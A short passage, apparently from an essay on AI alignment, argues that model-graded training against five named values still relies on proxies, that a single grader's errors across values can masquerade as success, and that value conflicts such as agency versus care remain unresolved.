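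This approach still needs proxies. If the company trains its model by having another model grade the answers against the five values, the grades are proxies too. One grader scoring all five values may make the same mistake about each, and the agreement between the scores would look like success. Naming agency and care as values also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, as with the addicted man who refuses treatment today but asked for it last month. Whoever writes the training examples or grades the answers still has to decide which request to follow.
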